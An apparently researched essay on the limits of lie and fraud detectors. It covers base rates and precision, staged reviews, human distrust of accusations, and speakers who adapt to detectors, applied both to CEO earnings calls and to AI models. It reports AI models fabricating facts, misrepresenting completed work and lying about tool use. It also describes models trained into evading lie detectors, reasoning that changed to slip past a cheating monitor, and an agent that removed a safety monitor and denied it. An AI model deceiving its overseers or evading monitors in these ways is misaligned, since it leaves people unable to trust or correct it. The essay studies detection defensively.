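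Larcker and Zakolyukina had 17,150 CEO texts, of which 274, or 1.6 percent, had the AAER label. Flagging about the top tenth of scores caught 24.7 percent of those cases and 9.9 percent of the other texts:

hits: 274 × 0.247 ≈ 68

false alarms: 16,876 × 0.0992 ≈ 1,674

So about 68 of 1,740 alarms, or 4 percent, were right, which is more than twice the rate from picking texts at random. The other flagged texts did not have the label, though some may be frauds that nobody has found.

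A stricter threshold helped only a little. When the model flagged half of the texts, its precision was 2.1 percent and it caught 67 percent of the cases. When it flagged only a tenth, its precision rose to 3.9 percent, but it missed three-quarters of the cases.

Precision was much higher, 19 percent, on the loosest label, but only because that label was more common, applying to 13.6 percent of the texts. The model was worse at recognising it, since an alarm multiplied the odds that the label applied by only 1.5, compared with 2.5 for AAERs.

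### What a balanced test hides

Known frauds are so rare that researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and other accounts. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Financial Statement Fraud* (2025) started with 2,014,827 firm-years, each covering one company's accounts for one year. Only 1,145 of them, or 0.06 percent, were known to be fraudulent. The researchers kept 1,046 of the frauds and matched them with an equal number of other firm-years from companies of similar size in the same countries. On companies held back for testing, their model correctly classified 242 of 295 fraudulent firm-years (82 percent) and 231 of 257 others (90 percent). Of its 268 alarms, 90 percent were correct.

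At the same error rates, the full collection would produce about 940 hits and 204,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.5 percent. The study warns that results from a balanced test may not carry over to populations where fraud is very rare.

The true rate of fraud is certainly higher than 0.06 percent, because most of the known cases came from SEC releases, while the firm-years came from all over the world. The next table shows how the model's precision would change with the base rate.

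| Firm-years that are fraudulent | Alarms that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.06% | 0.5% |

Dyck and colleagues estimated that roughly ten percent of large US companies commit fraud, including frauds that stay hidden. At that rate, almost half of the alarms would be right, provided the model detected hidden frauds as reliably as exposed ones.

The researchers also tried the model on Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after reports that it had manipulated its accounts from 2015 onwards. The model flagged 7 of 17 years, including 2015 and 2016 but not 2017 or 2018. Four of the seven were before 2008, a period for which much of the data was missing. The researchers count this as detecting the scandal, but add that such signals are suited to setting priorities, not to proving fraud.

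### One lie in 10,000 answers

Tests of AI lie detectors often contain about as many lies as honest answers too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe caught 73 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent, after the correction to its threshold. Suppose that a deployed model lies once in every 10,000 answers. A million answers would then contain 100 lies:

hits: 100 × 0.73 = 73

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

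Only 0.7 percent of the alarms would be right, so a reviewer would have to read about 138 flagged answers to find one lie. For half of the alarms to be right, there could be only 73 false ones:

required false positive rate = 73 / 999,900 ≈ 0.0073 percent

That is one false alarm in about 13,700 honest answers, and the detector would still have to catch 73 percent of the lies. Confirming such a low rate would take roughly 41,000 honest answers without a single false alarm, because if a detector flags none of n honest answers, the 95 percent upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Those answers would also have to resemble the ones the model gives in real use.

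Some evidence now exists on how often deployed models mislead people. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published rates for OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. An AI grader, which could read the models' reasoning, labeled a large sample of replies. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
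|---|---:|---:|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting what work it has completed | 256 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about its use of tools | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about one in 480 replies, roughly 20 times the rate assumed above. If the probe worked equally well on those lies, about 13 percent of its alarms would be right. The rate of these lies had tripled since GPT-5.2, so a precision estimate for one model may be badly wrong for the next.

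Some of the false statements in the table may be honest errors. The grader can also flag honest replies by mistake. If it did so for one in 1,000, it would add about 100 cases per 100,000 replies, half the reported figure for tools. Williams and colleagues say the graders have been validated but may be imperfect. Their figures exclude business accounts and coding agents.

No comparable figure exists for planned, strategic deception. Graders often rely on the model's reasoning to identify its intent, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The rate of one lie in 10,000 is an assumption, and the most serious lies could be much rarer.

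### Ranking and staged checks

Low precision matters less if an alarm only determines what someone reads next. An investigator with time to review 100 of the CEO texts would find, on average, 1.6 AAER cases by picking at random and about 4 by picking from the top tenth. The probe would help much more, because the 10,000 or so answers it flagged would contain 73 lies, compared with one lie in 10,000 answers chosen at random.

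Whether 138 reviews per lie is too many depends on what the lie could hide. That many reviews might be justified to catch an agent hiding its attempt to disable a safety monitor, but probably not to catch a chatbot that only pretended to look something up.

A second, more expensive check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the lies that the probe flagged and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest answers.

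| | Lies | Honest answers | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All answers | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the probe | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 66 | 100 | 40% |
| Same, if the two checks make similar mistakes | 66 | 1,000 | 6% |

The second check has to examine only 1 percent of the answers, which keeps the cost down. In the last row, it wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest answers that reach it, because it often makes the same mistakes as the probe. This could happen if both detectors tended to flag any answer about a hazardous subject. The second check is therefore better if it uses different evidence, such as an agent's log or a company's sales contracts, instead of judging the same words again.

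The second check cannot recover the 27 lies that the probe missed, which is a reason to set the first stage's threshold so that it flags more answers. It is also hard to measure how many lies the first stage misses, because a random sample of 10,000 of the answers it passed would contain, on average, 0.27 lies. OpenAI has this problem with its monitoring, which shows people only the interactions that look problematic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the system misses in open-ended real-world use.

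### Judging a model by many answers

An auditor may only need to know whether a model is lying about a particular subject, such as a hidden goal, rather than which answers are lies. In that case, the auditor can ask the model many questions about that subject and pool the results.

Suppose a weak detector flags 30 percent of lies and 10 percent of honest answers. Over 100 questions, an honest model would set off about 10 alarms, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that lied every time would set off about 30, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A cutoff of 20 alarms would classify either model correctly about 99 percent of the time.

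But this works only if the detector's errors on different answers are independent. If they are correlated, the answers contain less information:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on any two answers from the same model. With ρ = 0.2, 100 answers give only as much information as 4.8 independent ones. The standard deviation of the honest model's alarm count rises from 3 to about 14, so the model could easily set off more than 20 alarms. Asking 10,000 questions would barely help, because the effective number of independent answers cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

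Errors of this kind are common. Larcker and Zakolyukina expected an executive's wording to be correlated over time and adjusted their statistical tests for it. Missed lies can be correlated too. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes missed all 139 of a model's lies about hazardous questions at the standard threshold, so pooling its results would not have helped.

Control questions, like those Cooney and colleagues used, can help identify false alarms. If control questions set off alarms as often as questions about a suspected secret do, the alarms are not evidence of a secret.

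Pooling also works badly when most of the pooled answers are honest. With the probe described above, a model that lied once in 10,000 answers would set off about 10,072 alarms per million answers, compared with 10,000 for an honest model. Chance alone would typically move either total by about 100, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate would change the expected total by the same amount. An auditor therefore needs questions that a deceptive model would usually answer with a lie, which requires some idea of what the model might be hiding.

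### Two standards of proof

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model. Such a detector does not have to be very accurate, or even detect lying itself, as long as it responds to something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector could justify a claim such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal".

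For a verdict of innocence, missed lies matter more than false alarms. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies having it, and a detector with a true positive rate of 73 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent raises no alarm. The chance that the model has the goal is then:

0.5 × 0.27 / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 21 percent

To bring this down to 5 percent, the detector would have to catch about 95 percent of such lies. If the auditor had started with a 1 percent suspicion, the same result would have reduced it to 0.3 percent. Both figures easily meet the 95 percent standard, so the auditor would have met it without the test.

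Cooney and colleagues give arguments for both hopes. The weak one may be enough because the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it, and then even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. On the other hand, a model carrying out a sophisticated plan over many conversations would probably have to know its goal. Evidence of such a goal would be a better reason to expect further harm than a single bad action, which might be a one-off mistake.

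They think the strong hope is far from achievable for now. On GLM 5.1, their best detector that did not read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If it misjudged 9 percent of lies and 9 percent of honest answers, the absence of an alarm would lower a 50 percent suspicion of lying to 9 percent. For lies learned in training, the absence of an alarm would be even weaker evidence of honesty.

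### How people respond to an accusation

Most of these schemes end with a person deciding whether to believe the detector. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people short statements, half of them deceptive, about experiences such as surgery or a car accident. Each statement came with a rating from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants rated the statement themselves on the same scale. The detector was 54 percent accurate for some participants and 89 percent accurate for the others.

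People were reluctant to accept that a statement was a lie. When the more accurate detector rated a statement as a lie, they moved the rating towards truth by an average of 17 points out of 100. When it rated a statement as true, they moved the rating towards a lie by only 3 points. They also changed lie ratings more when the detector was more confident. Part of this could be due to the scale, since a rating at the extreme can move in only one direction. But their changes to truth ratings did not grow with the detector's confidence, so the scale can't explain all of it.

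These changes made the results worse. The more accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90 alone, but the people using it reached only 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, worry about making false accusations and overestimate their own ability to spot lies. The participants had no real-world incentive to be accurate (PsyPost, *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*), so professional reviewers may behave differently.

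Resisting accusations was a mistake in this experiment because half of the statements were lies. If only 2 percent had been lies, a detector that correctly classified 89 percent of lies and 89 percent of honest statements would have made false accusations 86 percent of the time it accused someone, and the participants' doubts would have been reasonable. Their habit of resisting the most confident accusations would still be a problem, because a well-calibrated detector's most confident accusations are the most likely to be right.

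Reviewers can also trust a detector too much. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some participants could choose whether to see an algorithm's predictions, while others always saw them. Those who chose to see the predictions were more likely to accept an accusation. A reviewer who consults a detector only when already suspicious may therefore be too quick to accept a false alarm.

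## What happens when the speaker adapts to the detector?

Larcker and Zakolyukina studied earnings calls from 2003 to 2007, when executives had little reason to expect a program to check their words for deception. Similarly, most AI models in detection tests gain nothing by fooling the detector. Once people act on a detector's results, speakers have a reason to learn which cues it uses and change them. The detector's accuracy can then fall even if the original tests were sound. Companies have already changed their language in response to programs that score the tone of their reports for investors.

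### Companies that write for machines

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether companies change their wording when they expect programs to read it. They collected 359,819 annual and quarterly reports that 13,763 companies filed from 2003 to 2016, and used the SEC's record of downloads from its website to estimate how many programs read each company's reports. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day, which is more than a person would read. By this measure, machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39 to 78 percent of all downloads. Five of the ten investment firms that downloaded the most were hedge funds known for computerised trading, such as Two Sigma. The measure doesn't show whether the programs analysed the reports they downloaded.

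In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative financial words, which changed what the programs were looking for and gave the researchers a way to test whether companies were responding. It became the leading list for scoring the tone of company documents. An older, general-purpose list from Harvard had been available since 1996. If companies were writing for programs, those with many machine readers should have cut words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

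Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends up to 2011, then diverged in their use of negative words from Loughran and McDonald's list. Each additional standard deviation of machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 of these words per 100, from an average of 1.63. In a 10,000-word report, that is about 10 fewer negative words out of 163. Words on the Harvard list did not become rarer. Companies with many machine readers also used fewer words that Loughran and McDonald had linked to lawsuits and uncertainty.

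Companies about to raise a lot of money from investors cut more negative words, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut fewer, presumably because playing down bad news could be used against them in court.

Two later tests also suggest that companies adapt to machine readers. After Google released BERT in 2018, investors could score whole sentences instead of counting words. Companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI then reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did. Cao and colleagues also ran an audio program on 43,462 recordings of earnings calls. It rated executives' voices as more positive at companies with more machine readers, even after allowing for how far profits had beaten forecasts. The voice result is weaker evidence of adaptation because it has no before-and-after comparison. Luke Ellis has admitted that, as head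 of the hedge fund Man Group, he took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up.

Negative words may also have dropped because companies were recovering from the financial crisis and had less bad news to report. The result held when the researchers allowed for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, so the recovery probably doesn't explain all of the drop. The timing is also less exact than it looks, since a draft of the paper that introduced the word list had been online since 2009.

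These changes in wording don't show that companies were lying. A company that writes "sales were lower" instead of "sales declined" has told investors the same thing, and Cao and colleagues did not separate companies with false accounts from the rest. Honest companies change their wording too, which is a problem for fraud detection. Brown and colleagues found that negative words were only 0.03 percentage points more common in filings that led to an AAER than in others. The shift associated with extra machine readers was about 0.1 percentage points, roughly three times as large. Among the words that became rarer after 2011, "restatement" had the largest percentage drop, followed by "declined" and "misstatement". A detector trained on older reports could misclassify newer ones because of this change in style.

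### Rehearsed answers and AI-written scripts

Executives also prepare carefully for human listeners. *Managing the Narrative* (Call, 2018) describes a survey of 610 investor relations officers, who handle a company's dealings with shareholders and analysts. About 84 percent had considerable influence over the prepared remarks on earnings calls. They prepared by writing a script, listing likely questions with answers, planning for unexpected questions and rehearsing. Most also said analysts did them an important service by telling them in advance what to expect.

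Many of the executives' answers were probably prepared in advance, which may explain why Larcker and Zakolyukina's models did about as well on answers as on prepared remarks. Preparation also weakens the connection between wording and lying, because an officer who drafts the script may believe accounts that the finance chief knows are false.

Companies can now use language models to write their earnings-call scripts. In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (2025), Irons ran two commercial detectors of AI-written text on earnings calls from around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. AI-like text became significantly more common in prepared remarks but not in managers' answers. It was more positive than other text and expressed less uncertainty. Its tone was also less closely related to share returns, which suggests investors learned less from it.

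If a language model drafts an executive's remarks, their style is poor evidence of what the executive was thinking or feeling. Comparing executives with their own earlier calls has produced some of the best evidence that lying changes wording, but this method could also mislead, because a chief executive who started using AI last quarter would sound different whether or not they were lying. For now, answers to questions may be better evidence.

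Managers do not seem to use AI-written scripts mainly to deceive, however. *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, also found that AI-written language was more positive, but managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used it less. Calls with more of it were followed by smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, whereas one would expect larger errors if the scripts were hiding bad news. Both studies rely on software that estimates whether text is AI-written. This software would miss managers who disguised their use of AI, and managers with something to hide have the most reason to disguise it.

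Companies can also adapt by saying less, and a detector that scores wording can't assess what they leave out. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, companies whose information AI processed more often voluntarily disclosed less.

### Which cues lose their value first

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a game between two players. One publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other sees the rule and decides whether to change anything before being judged by it. The paper's example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

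In the simplest version, a speaker changes a feature if:

benefit of passing > cost of the change

Suppose a detector adds up points for several cues and flags any company above a threshold. The cost of getting below the threshold by changing a single cue is:

cost = (points to lose / points per unit of the cue) × cost per unit

A speaker who wants to pass will start with the cue that moves the score most per unit of cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) sets this out for costs that add up across cues. In an invented example, a company with false accounts must lower its score by 6 points to pass, and passing is worth $100,000 to it.

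| What the company changes | Points lost per change | Cost per change | Changes needed | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A negative word | 0.1 | $50 | 60 | $3,000 |
| A topic in its report | 2 | $20,000 | 3 | $60,000 |
| A suspicious accounting figure | 3 | $1 million | 2 | $2 million |
| A record held by an outsider | 6 | $5 million | 1 | $5 million |

The company will change 60 words to pass a detector that counts words. If the detector stops counting words, the company will change three topics instead, because that costs $60,000 and passing is worth $100,000. If the detector uses only accounting figures and outside records, passing costs more than it is worth, so the company stays flagged.

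The amounts are made up, but the order is probably right. Wording is easiest to change because an editor can replace a word without changing any facts. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reported that lies reworded by a language model mostly got past a text classifier. Topics are harder to change because investors expect to read about a merger or a cash shortage, and a company that leaves one out may face a lawsuit.

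Accounting figures are even harder to disguise. Managers who commit fraud try to make their altered figures believable, but making profits look entirely normal may mean inventing less profit, which defeats the purpose of the fraud. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about spam. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to harmful software makes the message useless. Records such as a bank's statement or a customer's copy of a contract are hardest to change because someone outside the company holds them.

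In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*) directly measured how hard it is for people to change different phone habits. They gave 1,557 people an app that recorded their phone use, and paid them to change particular habits. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Simple measures, such as the average length of calls, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much the length varied.

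The researchers then offered people money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When they revealed the rules, standard algorithms lost an average of 23 percent of their performance. Algorithms that gave less weight to easily changed habits lost only about 8 percent. The stakes were small and the participants weren't hiding a crime, but the result suggests that a detector can keep working after its rules are revealed if its designer accounts for how hard each cue is to change. This adjustment makes the detector somewhat less accurate on people who aren't trying to fool it.

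Developers can also keep a detector's rules secret, but people can often work them out from who passes and who doesn't. Another option is to retrain the detector after speakers adapt. Björkegren and colleagues note that this cycle of adapting and retraining may never stabilize, and that it works badly when feedback is slow. The problem is especially bad for fraud researchers, because years can pass between a false report and an enforcement action. By the time they have labeled examples of a new style of lying, companies may have switched to another.

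### How models can adapt without trying

An executive has to decide to avoid a cue, but an AI model can end up avoiding one without any such decision. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, and 10 turn out to be deceptive. A detector catches 8 of these, and the developer discards them. The share of deceptive versions falls from 10 percent to 2 of 92, or about 2 percent. But the detector misses both of the deceptive versions that remain, even though no version changed its behaviour or tried to hide.

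Training can have the same effect within a single model, by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a training scheme in which a lie detector helped to decide which answers to reward. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. The higher reward for undetected lies represents human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice it. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average reward for lying is:

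2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

Lying therefore scores higher than honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. A detector that catches 80 percent makes the average lie worth −0.4 points, which is less than an honest answer earns. But some kinds of lie may be much harder to detect than others. If the detector almost never catches one kind, those lies earn nearly 2 points each, and training will favour them if the model produces any.

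In experiments with small Llama models, some training runs produced honest models, while others produced models that gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time and evaded the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more lies and when training kept the model close to an honest starting version. It was also more likely when the model learned from a fixed set of answers instead of generating its own, which made it less likely to find lies that the detector missed. With fixed answers, the rate of deception stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

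This is evidence that training can defeat a monitor built on internal states, but the monitor was unusual because it used the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. The trained models therefore learned to write lies that a fixed monitor didn't detect, which is closer to fooling a text judge than to hiding an internal state.

Written reasoning can adapt in the same way. Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. A developer who wants to keep a detector useful for auditing therefore has a good reason to keep it out of training, even though training with it might make the model more honest.

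### Are internal states harder to change than words?

The main reason to think so is that a model can word a lie in many ways but may need to keep track of the truth in all of them. An agent that hides a failed backup has to remember that the backup failed, or it may contradict itself later. Removing that knowledge could make it worse at lying, much as removing the link from a spam email makes the email useless to the spammer.

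But unlike a bank's records, which someone else controls, a model's activations depend on its own parameters, which training changes. A probe also uses only part of the information in the activations, so a model might keep the knowledge but represent it in a way the probe doesn't detect. How much capability the model would lose by doing this is unknown, and the answer may differ between a simple probe and a broader one.

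A model that has only its instructions to go on is in a different position. It can choose other words, but there is little reason to think it can choose its activations. A small study from June 2026 tested this. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a measure called residual rank, which is the share of the structure in a model's activations that lies outside their eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values / sum of all singular values)

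Singular values measure how strongly the activations vary along each direction. If the eight largest make up 80 percent of the total, the residual rank is 0.2. Nyoma expected the residual rank to be higher during a lie, because the model would represent both the truth and the false answer.

Two models, with 7 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, played a bluffing game in which they knew the answer to a question and had to make up a lie that the user would believe. They also answered the same questions truthfully to help a teammate. Residual rank separated the lies from the truthful answers perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The AUC was still 1 after Nyoma added an instruction to make the lie sound natural, so that the user would never suspect it.

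Telling these models to conceal a lie left it just as detectable from their internals. But the result covers only 24 facts for one model and 11 for the other. The instructions for lying and for telling the truth also differed, so the measure could have reflected the instructions instead of the lie. Residual rank was even higher for the concealed lies, but those prompts were longer, which can raise it. The models were also trying to fool a user, not a detector, and had no way of knowing what the detector measured.

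Another of Nyoma's results makes the signal look less secure. In a smaller model, a direction in the activations separated lies from honest answers. But in eight attempts each way, adding it to an honest answer never produced a coherent lie, and subtracting it from a lie never restored the truth. If a signal accompanies lying without helping to cause it, training might be able to remove the signal and leave the lying intact. Nyoma leaves open whether a model could be trained to suppress residual rank without losing its knowledge.

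Half of the prompts Cooney and colleagues used to make models lie also told the models to keep up the lie when challenged, which made the lies harder to catch for detectors that ask follow-up questions. But the researchers did not train any models to evade their detectors, and they call doing so an important next step. One established way to do it is to have one team build models that lie while another tries to catch them without too many false alarms.

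Until someone runs such tests, records that a model cannot alter are a safer basis for judging its honesty than its words or its activations. If a log shows that a backup failed, an agent cannot change that entry by rewording its report or representing the failure differently internally. It could edit the log, however, so the protection depends on the agent's permissions. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so had enough access to interfere with the evidence as well as misreport what it had done.
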